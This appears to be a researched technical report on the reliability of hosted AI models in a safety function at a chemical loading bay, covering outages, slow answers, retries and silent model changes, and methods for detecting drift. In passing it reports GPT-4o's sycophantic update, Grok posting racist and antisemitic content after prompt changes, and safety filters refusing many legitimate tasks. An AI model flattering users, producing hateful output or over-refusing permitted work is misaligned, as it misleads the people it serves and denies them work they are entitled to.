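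Later that month, on 20 October, Amazon Web Services had a major outage in its northern Virginia region. According to Amazon, the cause was the automated system that maintains DNS records, which tell computers where to find a service. Amazon ran several copies of the program that updates these records so that one could fail safely, but this did not prevent the outage because the fault lay in how the copies interacted. One copy ran late and overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the entry for a central database service empty. Many other Amazon services rely on that database, and some did not recover until the afternoon. Perplexity, an AI search company that uses Amazon Web Services, also went down.

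Spreading equipment over several regions did little to help on 12 June 2025, when Google Cloud failed worldwide. According to Google's report, the outage began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each API request has permission and is within its quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control that could not handle blank fields. When a policy with blank fields entered the system, Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Part of Cloudflare's storage ran on Google Cloud, so several Cloudflare services also failed for more than two hours. A customer who had chosen Google and Cloudflare as separate suppliers could therefore have lost services from both at once.

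Cloudflare also runs a content network, a set of servers around the world that deliver other companies' web pages to visitors and filter out attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. The larger file exceeded a limit in Cloudflare's server software and caused it to crash. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude's website, even though the models behind them were presumably running as usual. This is better evidence of a common cause than the events of September 2026, because Cloudflare published an explanation of the failure and both AI companies used its network.

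Login and account failures can also disable both the main model and its backup, mostly when the same provider hosts both. In one incident at OpenAI, a configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, so authentication failed across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. A backup model from the same company gives an operator no protection against this kind of failure. The backup should at least have a separate account with a separate company, which also guards against an unpaid bill or a spending limit stopping both models.

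Customers can spread a failure from one provider to another by switching to a backup. If two providers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and one goes down, a quarter of its traffic is enough to fill the other. Automatic failover, software that switches to a backup without waiting for a person, makes the surge faster. This may have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT was down from 07:33 to 10:17 Pacific time and both Claude and Perplexity had trouble the same morning. The other two recovered sooner, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). A rush of displaced users could explain this pattern, but so could a wider infrastructure fault. The bay adds almost nothing to such a surge, but its requests wait in the same queue as everyone else's.

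### Shared parts on the operator's side

The largest shared causes may be on the operator's own premises. The 0.006 for the bay's first route includes 0.001 for the site's internet connection. If the operator sends both providers' traffic over that connection to save the cost of a mobile link, both routes will be down together at least 0.1% of the time. That is over 40 times the figure for independent routes and more than twice the figure for a β of 10%.

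A gateway has the same effect. It is a program that forwards each of the site's requests to whichever provider is working. It saves the integrator from writing the switching logic into every controller, and some companies sell it as a hosted service. But every request passes through it, so a gateway that is available 99.9% of the time adds another 0.001 to the PFD. The bay could avoid that by putting the switching logic in the local controller, which it needs anyway.

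The computers on the site can also fail together. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows machines, which crashed and in many cases could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, including those at some 911 centres. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed, many of which a technician had to repair in person. If a similar update crashed the computer that sends the bay's frames, the bay would lose both providers at once, along with any local backup model installed on that computer.

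A backup can also be broken long before anyone needs it. The key may have expired, or the provider may have changed the format of its replies, and nobody finds out while the first provider is working. Suppose the backup breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, and staff test it once a year. A fault then lies hidden for half a year on average, so the backup is broken for 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of the time. Both routes would be out for

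0.006 × 0.05 = 0.0003

of the time from this cause alone, nearly as much as from a β of 10%. Monthly tests would cut the figure to 0.000025. Ticong recommends a test that suits the bay well: take the primary model out of use for a while and check that the work continues without anyone having to request access or change the set-up. The operator should do this with a simulated release and time how long the valve takes to close. The bay could also send a small share of its ordinary frames to the backup every hour, which would expose a dead key the same day.

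### When the hazard removes the service

So far the outages have been unrelated to the release. But sometimes the same event creates the danger and disables the protection, and then a service's uptime percentage is the wrong number to use.

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire in San Francisco contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic signals out across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the company had also programmed them to ask remote staff for confirmation in some cases. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests for confirmation came in a burst, and staff fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

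The remote helpers here were people, but a hosted model with limited capacity could fail in the same way. On an ordinary day, a car meets a dark traffic signal only now and then, so a small team can answer promptly, and months of records would show a quick and dependable service. Those records could not have shown how the team would cope when the power cut made a great many cars need help at once. Stopping was also a poor safe state in this case, because a stopped car can block a junction that fire engines need, even if its passengers are safe.

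At the loading bay, suppose that one release in ten begins with a power cut. The loading pump stops abruptly, the surge in pressure opens a joint, and the chemical escapes. The cameras, controller and valve have batteries, but the network equipment that connects them to both providers does not. The safety function then fails on every one of those releases, which contributes

0.1 × 1 = 0.1

to the PFD. That is ten times the bay's target, and it means an unstopped release about once in 50 years. If only one release in a hundred began this way, it would still use up the entire allowance. Both providers could be available 100% of the time and the result would be the same.

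A battery for the network equipment would remove this link, provided the mobile mast and the internet company's street cabinet also have power. A local model would remove the need for the connection. To find other such links, the operator can go through each way a release might start, such as a power cut, a lightning strike or a tanker driving off with the hose attached, and work out what the same event would do to the cameras, cables and connection.

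## Answers that arrive too late

A hosted model can be running normally, according to its status page, and still answer too late to close the valve. In the worst case at the loading bay, the answer that confirms a release must arrive within 12 seconds, between second 10 and second 22, and a later answer is no more useful than an outage.

A service's average response time is a poor guide to whether it can meet such a limit. Suppose one service answers every request in 5 seconds, while another answers 99% of requests in 1 second and the rest in 60. The second has a lower average, 1.6 seconds, but it would miss one release in a hundred, the bay's whole allowance, while the first would miss none. Engineers therefore look at the slowest few answers, known as the tail, and describe them with percentiles. If the 99th percentile is 7 seconds, one answer in a hundred takes longer than that.

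A service that usually responds quickly can still be much slower on some requests. In one test of the software that serves models, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) measured a median of 0.52 seconds before the answer began, but a 95th percentile of 12.5 seconds. With that service, one answer in 20 would not have begun by the bay's deadline.

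Providers' published speed targets have the same weakness. Microsoft and OpenAI both set targets for their faster, more expensive tiers, but base them on the median request. Nearly half of all requests could take a minute without changing the median. Microsoft makes no commitment on speed for its ordinary pay-per-use service.

### Late answers in the failure budget

Suppose that 0.5% of answers take longer than 12 seconds. Missing answers already account for 0.006 of the bay's allowed PFD of 0.01, and late ones add to that:

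0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011

The bay now misses its target even if the valve never sticks and the model recognises every release. The 0.006 may already include some late answers, since timeouts made up about 40% of the engine failures that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. The operator can avoid counting them twice by logging a single figure, the share of calls that return no usable answer within 12 seconds.

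Counting every late answer as a failure is slightly pessimistic. The camera takes two more frames, at seconds 15 and 20, and the valve still closes in time if the model answers the first within 7 seconds or the second within 2. If delays were independent, a fast model would nearly always meet one of these limits. But a provider that is slow at second 10 is probably still slow at second 15, so it is safer not to rely on the later frames.

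Measurements can't give a true upper limit either. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) used the usual method. It ran each of three models 300 times on a local workstation and took each model's slowest answer as its deadline, which was 186 milliseconds for the smallest model and 613 for the largest. Even if conditions never change, the next answer has a 1 in 301 chance (0.33%) of being slower than all 300 before it. That chance is a third of the bay's allowance.

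### Where the time goes

The bay's clock starts at the release, some time before the site sends a request. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) asked hosted Claude models to accept or reject samples in a simulated automated laboratory, with a fixed action replacing any late answer. In one version, they started the clock when the measurement became available. Their own software took a median of 4.6 seconds to prepare and space out requests, and this alone made at least 96.5% of answers miss a 2.1-second deadline. Software at the bay that collected frames into batches would cause the same kind of delay.

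Network delay is often a smaller problem than it seems. *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026) proves, for a simple mathematical model, that a remote computer answers sooner than a local one whenever the network delay is less than the computing time saved. But the operator can't guarantee that this condition will hold on every call.

At the provider, the request may wait in a queue and then share a chip with other requests. Barazandeh and colleagues measured both effects by running a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single chip. With 8 simultaneous requests, 79.2% of its reasoning answers arrived within 45 seconds, compared with 1.4% with 56 requests. The average time from the start of the burst to the first token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 2 seconds to 10, and the time spent writing the answer rose from 37 seconds to 77. The chip's total output tripled, so someone monitoring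 only that figure would have thought the server was doing well. A large provider can spread requests over many chips, but its customers still share them.

*What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (Bian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much response times vary by sending the same request to several providers every hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, took between 6.5 and 450 seconds, while the time for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly varied. In a later test, paying for OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds and made it steadier. These models are now old, and 120 calls per model are too few to measure a 99th percentile, but the difference between providers is large.

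The model next reads the input. *Isonomy* (2026) reports that adding roughly 98,000 to 131,000 input tokens delayed the first output token by 0.4 to 2.1 seconds at three commercial providers. A single camera frame is far smaller, so this step should add little delay at the bay unless the integrator attaches a long history.

Writing the answer usually takes longer. *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) measured about 115 tokens a second for Claude Opus 5.5 and 244 for the smaller Haiku 5.5. A one-word verdict takes almost no time at either speed, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take Opus 8.7 seconds, nearly three-quarters of the time the bay has. Safety classifiers may add a further delay, which the customer can't separate from the rest of the response time.

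### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and the number of steps varies from case to case. This raises the median response time and widens the spread. The table compares three sets of measurements. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) covers 27 calls that adjusted the scheduling of computing tasks for self-driving vehicles. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) timed the switch from one provider to another with 100 conversations running at once, using older models.

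| Calls | Source | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning off | Barazandeh and colleagues | 0.88 s | – | 2.41 s |
| Haiku 5.5, low reasoning effort | Barazandeh and colleagues | 2.06 s | – | 6.99 s |
| Vehicle task scheduling | *When Do LLM Agents Help?* | 2.8 s | 4.3 s | – |
| Switch to a backup under load | Pandey and Singh | 4.3 s | 18.2 s | 18.8 s |

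The first two rows would suit the bay. But in a related test at high reasoning effort, Haiku's 99th-percentile response time was 14.2 seconds, so at least 1% of answers would have missed the bay's deadline, using up its entire allowed PFD. The extra effort did not detectably improve the decisions. All of these Haiku requests were short texts sent one at a time, so images and busier periods could make the slowest answers even slower.

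Operators can't turn reasoning off on every model. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists several models, including Opus 5.5, where reasoning is always on, but customers can disable it on Haiku 5.5.

Difficult cases take longest and may matter most. In tests by Barazandeh and colleagues, the median time rose from 2.8 seconds for easy decisions to 7.8 for hard ones with Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 with Fable 5.1. With Haiku set to low-effort reasoning and a 2.1-second deadline, late answers improved on the fixed action about five times as much as punctual ones did. Nearly all the punctual answers had involved no reasoning.

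Almost all of the 31.5 million frames between one real release and the next show an ordinary tanker, which a model can classify quickly. It might take much longer to classify a thin cloud of vapour half hidden by steam. The bay's log could therefore show an acceptable 99th percentile response time even if the model responds too slowly to a real release, so the operator needs to time the model on simulated releases, including ambiguous ones.

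An agent makes several model calls and uses other software between them, so the delays of every step add up. If each of five calls in a row has a 1% chance of being very slow, the chance that at least one is very slow is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Bian and colleagues found that an agent took a median of about 6 seconds to fetch and read a web page, which is about half of the bay's 12 seconds.

### Retries and rate limits

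Software usually retries a request that gets no answer. Anthropic's client library retries twice by default and allows requests to last up to 10 minutes. With those settings, the bay's software could still be waiting for its first answer more than nine minutes after the harm.

A shorter timeout is necessary, but it can make failures more frequent. Suppose the controller needs an answer within 12 seconds, and that 2% of answers take longer than 6 seconds and 0.5% take longer than 12. If the controller gives up after 6 seconds and tries again, the second attempt has only 6 seconds left. With independent delays, both attempts would fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the controller had simply waited. But if the provider is having a slow spell and half of the retries are slow too, both attempts fail 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, twice as often as with waiting. The controller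 can avoid this by leaving the first request open while it sends the second, and acting on whichever answer comes first.

Some requests fail immediately because the customer has reached a rate limit, a cap on how much it may use the service in a given period. The standard remedy is to wait longer before each retry. Pandey and Singh used waits of 1 to 2 seconds, then 2 to 3, then 4 to 5. Those three waits alone would take up 7 to 10 of the bay's 12 seconds.

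They adopted the schedule after a simpler one failed. When 100 conversations switched at once to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute, those whose requests were rejected all waited 2 seconds and tried again at the same moment. The backup never recovered, and the system that forwarded the requests crashed. A backup with that limit could serve only one loading bay making 12 calls a minute.

Paid limits are much higher, but the bay may share them with the rest of the company. OpenAI limits how suddenly traffic can grow in its faster tier and counts all of a customer's traffic towards that limit, so a separate project for the bay would not protect it from a large job in another department. Microsoft explains that uneven traffic on its standard service can trigger rejections before the customer reaches its quota. Reserved capacity avoids much of this competition but does not prevent every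 delay. In one case that Microsoft investigated, requests on reserved capacity that normally finished in seconds occasionally hit a 60-second timeout, even though the capacity was not overloaded.

### Slow answers and misleading errors across providers

The broadest data on slow answers come from *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, published in May 2026. It uses sampled request logs and continuous speed measurements that AI Ping, a service for comparing and routing between providers, collected from October to December 2025. AI Ping listed 29 companies serving openly published models. The study calculated how often answers exceeded a time threshold for each provider and each model.

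Some providers handled over a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them, while others were slow on nearly 5% despite having less traffic. The rate also varied by model, reaching about 1.49% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so an operator needs the figure for its own combination of provider and model.

AI Ping has not published the threshold, so the results are hard to apply. If it were 12 seconds, the best providers would add less than 0.003 to the bay's PFD and the worst about 0.05, five times the allowance. If it were 60 seconds, even the best might be unusable. Several employees of the company behind AI Ping co-wrote the study, and the company gains if customers think providers differ enough to need a routing service. The study discloses this. Bian and colleagues independently found large differences, so the differences between providers are probably real, even if their size is uncertain.

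The same study found that some failed calls returned a success code with an error message, while others returned a success code with no content. Some providers reported their own faults with a code meant for errors in the customer's request, which could lead a controller to give up when a retry would have worked. The study describes how common these errors were only in rough terms, such as "very high" and "occasional".

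Anthropic warns of a related problem with streaming, in which the provider sends an answer piece by piece. An error can occur after the success code has arrived. If the bay's controller stopped its timer on receiving that code, it could wait indefinitely for the rest of the answer. Only a complete, valid answer should reset that timer or any watchdog timer that forces a safe action when answers stop.

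### Machines, process plants and power grids

Twelve seconds is far longer than machine protection usually allows. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety sensors around machines, is based on a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. A light curtain reacts within a few hundredths of a second, so it can stand close to the machine. At Haiku's 99th-percentile response time of 2.41 seconds, a person would walk 3.9 metres before the answer arrived, and would keep walking while the machine stopped.

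In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) ran into this limit when they tested hosted models that direct a humanoid robot. Their rules require the robot to stop moving if its camera disconnects, and they allowed the model half a second for the round trip, during which someone walking covers 0.8 metres. They recommend that conventional monitors enforce hard limits, such as stopping the robot when a person comes within half a metre.

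Late answers are just as much a problem in driving. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models in simulation with deadlines of 500 and 200 milliseconds, repeating the previous command whenever an answer was late. One model kept driving and collided. Another took about a second per answer, missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and never left the starting point.

Process safety times in process plants vary much more, from seconds to hours. A tank that takes 20 minutes to overflow leaves time for several retries, a second provider and a telephone call. A common rule of thumb is that the safety function should take no more than half of the process safety time, to leave a margin for error. The bay would fail that test, because its second frame and valve alone take 18 seconds, and half of its 30 seconds is 15. With one frame a second, the second frame would come at second 2 at the latest,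 leaving 5 seconds for the answer. Haiku's 99th percentile response time fits within that only with reasoning off.

In a power grid, protective relays and circuit breakers typically have about a tenth of a second to isolate a fault on a major line, which rules out every hosted model in the table. Grid operators adjust generator output every few seconds, so a typical answer might arrive in time but a slow one would not. Planning output minutes ahead leaves more time for an answer. The vehicle scheduler in *When Do LLM Agents Help?* divides the work similarly. The model changes the settings occasionally, faster software handles each task, and the last settings stay in use if a new answer is late.

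## Models that change while their name stays the same

A quick answer helps the loading bay only if the model still recognises a release as well as it did when the integrator tested it. A change that nobody tells the operator about can make the model worse at this without causing any failed calls or late answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, warn that an API can pass every ordinary health check while its output drifts.

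The damage depends on how much worse the model gets and how soon somebody notices. Suppose that one change a year makes the model miss 20% of releases, and that it lasts for 30 days. It then adds

0.2 × 30/365 = 0.016

to the PFD, more than the bay's whole allowance of 0.01. If the operator noticed within a day and stopped loading, the same change would add less than 0.0006.

### Names that move to a different model

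An alias moves to newer models by design, so an operator who uses one should expect changes. Some customers choose a dated name to avoid changes, but Google has redirected at least one dated name to a newer model. On 6 May 2025 it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a name ending in 05-06. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, told developers that the earlier name, ending in 03-25, now pointed to the new version and that they didn't need to do anything.

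Google had announced the switch on its blog, but not every customer read the post. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer complained of getting unusable, cut-off answers for a week and spending hours looking for a mistake in the code. The customer had requested the 03-25 model, but a field in the response named the 05-06 model. Google later redirected the 05-06 name too, according to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*

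Both were preview models, which are a poor choice for a safety function in any case. The bay's controller could compare the model name in each reply with the one it requested. This simple check would have detected both redirections on the first call, but it can't detect a change that leaves the name in the reply the same.

In chat products, a model's name is an even less reliable guide to its behaviour. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year without changing its name. Another update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.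 The rollback took about 24 hours.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it released the update anyway. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

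A tendency to flatter might not matter in a model that looks for gas clouds, but it could matter a great deal in a support chatbot that checks messages for signs of a mental-health crisis. An employee in danger may insist that everything is fine, and a more agreeable model may accept this. The April update went to ChatGPT, but API customers who use OpenAI's chat-latest alias, which follows ChatGPT, would be exposed to similar updates.

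### Changes to the prompts and filters around a model

Software often adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, to every request. Anyone who can edit this prompt can alter how the model behaves without changing its weights.

Grok changed while keeping its name at least twice in 2025. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X. The bot began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI, which made Grok at the time, said that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish the prompts, add further checks and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February,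 according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

Less than two months later, an ordinary software update brought back old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people. The bot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Restricting who may edit a prompt doesn't help much if a change elsewhere in the software can alter it.

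xAI described these as faults in the bot on X, so companies that called Grok through the API with their own prompts may not have noticed anything. At the bay, the integrator writes the instruction to check each frame for a release. If the integrator serves many sites from one server, an employee could reword that instruction for all of them in a minute. The provider's model would be exactly the one the operator tested, and the operator would have no reason to look for a problem.

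Even one sensible-looking instruction can make a model perform worse. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

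Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse that spring. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays, and on 26 March a bug began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

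None of this affected the API, but API customers can still learn from the change of default. Anthropic explained it in a dialog box inside the product, which a controller at a loading bay won't read. The bay's software should explicitly set the reasoning effort and every other available option in each request, so that a new default has no effect.

Safety filters are harder to control because they belong to the provider. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI model engineering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in place of Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, and that Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. API customers got a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback to Opus 4.8.

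The filters caught a good deal of legitimate work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Opus 4.8 step in on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. On another test, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. According to the article, Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so these rates could change from day to day.

The bay's instruction mentions a release of a hazardous chemical, which a chemistry filter might flag. If the words alone triggered the filter, every call would fail and the operator would find out within a minute. It would be worse if the filter also responded to the image and blocked only frames that showed a toxic cloud, because millions of ordinary frames would pass and the first refusal would come during a real release. The controller must therefore treat a refusal as a missing answer, never as a negative.

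A provider can also remove options that customers use to adjust its filters. Techzine reported in 2025 that an update to Gemini had disrupted a victim-support app that relied on adjustable safety settings to handle sensitive content. The app's developer asked Google to restore the settings. Such an app needs the model to read descriptions of violence, so a stricter filter may block the most important messages.

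### Compressed weights, rerouted requests and serving faults

Quantization compresses a model by storing each of its weights with less precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but its answers change slightly. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect substituted models, providers usually do not document the software that runs a model or the settings that control its randomness. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic promises that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand or for any other reason, but customers have no direct way to check this.

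A provider, or a company between it and the customer, can also send some requests to another model. *KBF* (2026) examines relays, third parties that resell access to well-known models and decide which model answers each request. A relay can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* treats substitution of a small share of requests as both the hardest case to detect and the most tempting, because it saves money while most answers stay the same. An integrator's server sits between the operator and the provider, as a relay does, so the operator should ask for a contract or logs that show where the frames go.

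Faults can also change a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some Claude answers. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Opus 3. The company listed its API among the affected services.

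Routing errors at first sent only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests to misconfigured servers, but the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). InfoQ also notes that Anthropic runs its models on three different hardware platforms, so it has to keep a model's behaviour the same on all three.

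The effect on the bay would have depended on how the router distributed requests. The estimates here assume, pessimistically, that a misrouted request always misses the release. If 16% of calls were misrouted at random and the model answered within 2 seconds, the bay would again have four calls in which to get two consecutive positives, and it would miss about 7% of releases. If the router kept each customer on the same server, 84% of customers would have been unaffected and the other 16% would have had no protection. The actual answers to misrouted requests were worse than usual but not useless, so the true loss would have been smaller.

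Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. The bay's operator could not have sent such a report, because the correct answer to all 31.5 million frames between real releases is that nothing is wrong, and a model that could no longer recognise any release would give the same answer. The operator might therefore notice the fault only after an accident, whereas a programmer notices bad code within minutes.

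Anthropic said that it does not typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, but that the scope and complexity of these problems justified it (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic and other providers may therefore never publicly explain smaller faults.

Routine hardware changes can alter answers too. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts, totaling 800 requests, and compares the spread of answers with that of an earlier set. In December 2025 it flagged a change at Parasail, a company that serves openly published models. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed. The monitor also compared providers of an open model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. It found no change at the company that created the model, but it detected a change in nearly every check of another provider, DeepInfra.

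### Tracking log probabilities

A remotely hosted model's answers to the same question vary even when the model stays the same. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Asking the same question every day and comparing the answers is the simplest way to look for a change in the model, but a useful test has to separate a real change from this background variation.

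*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detects such changes with a request that costs almost nothing. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as logprobs. A probability of 0.5 has a logprob of about −0.7, and a probability of 0.05 has one of about −3.0. Logprobs contain far more information than the token, because they can shift while the most likely token stays the same.

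The method has five steps:

1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the logprobs. APIs that support this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect N such replies from each of two periods.
3. For each token, average its logprob over the N replies from each period. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
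4. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences over all the tokens is the statistic S.
5. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and calculate S again. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

With n tokens, and with aᵢ and bᵢ as the averages for token i in the two periods, the statistic is

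S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.7, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first week, and −0.9, −1.0 and −3.5 in the second. The average absolute difference is then S = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.5)/3 = 0.3. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.3 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and background variation is an unlikely explanation for the difference. This method, called a permutation test, doesn't require knowing in advance how much the logprobs normally vary.

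To test how well this works, Chauvin and colleagues took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each. They trained some a little further, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They rated each detection method by its AUC, the chance that it scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

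| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Scores on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text of 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on one round of sampling an hour at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The method's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its main advantage is its price, which is more than 2,000 times lower. It was also better at finding very small changes, and could usually detect a single step of further training or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand.

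All three methods performed poorly on LoRA, a lightweight form of training that adjusts a model through small added matrices. In one model, a single step of LoRA moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary training. A change that small may have no practical effect, but its size alone isn't enough to be sure.

### Suspected changes at real providers

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies. They compared each set of 24 replies with the set before it. A simple p-value threshold of 0.05 would have produced about one false alarm a day for each endpoint, so they counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical token in the list has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

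They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table gives results for six of the providers, with tracking time summed over each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
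| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| All providers studied | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

OpenAI's endpoints showed no large changes in 6.9 years of tracking, which is reassuring, but the record is short. If each endpoint changed 0.43 times a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no change in that time. The data are therefore compatible with one large change per endpoint every two years or so. They also can't rule out smaller changes, which the strict rule was meant to ignore.

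Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But if the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, the open-model endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year and the closed-model ones about 0.27 times, so the difference is probably real. Publishing a model's weights fixes the weights, but each provider still chooses its own software, chips and compression. An operator who picks an open model for its stability also needs to control how it is run.

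Chauvin and colleagues could not check whether any suspected change had really happened. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Given the strict rule, random variation is unlikely to have caused most of the 37 changes, but the rule does not show what caused them.

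The bay may not be able to use this method, because only 23% of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs. Those that did included all of xAI's models, several of OpenAI's and many open ones. A provider can also withdraw the option or make it more expensive. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

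### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a change-detection method that needs only the model's ordinary output. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses among possible tokens, and at temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely one. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied as most likely, the slight background variation between calls is enough to make the model alternate between them. B3IT uses prompts that produce such ties, known as border inputs.

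A border input is very sensitive to change. A model gives each token a score, and for two tokens whose scores differ by d, the chance of choosing the higher one at temperature T is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When two tokens have exactly equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose a small change in the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises only to 50.25%, and it would take tens of thousands of calls to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its chance rises to 99.995%, so the other token is almost never chosen.

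Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They then sample each of these 50 times to learn which answers are normal. For each later check, they send five border inputs three times each. The model has probably not changed if the answers still vary, but it probably has if most of the prompts now produce only one answer.

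Several prompts are needed because an unbroken tie can look broken by chance. If two answers are equally likely and the calls are independent, three calls will all give the same answer with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. This will happen by chance on all five prompts about once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks, or about once in three years of daily checks.

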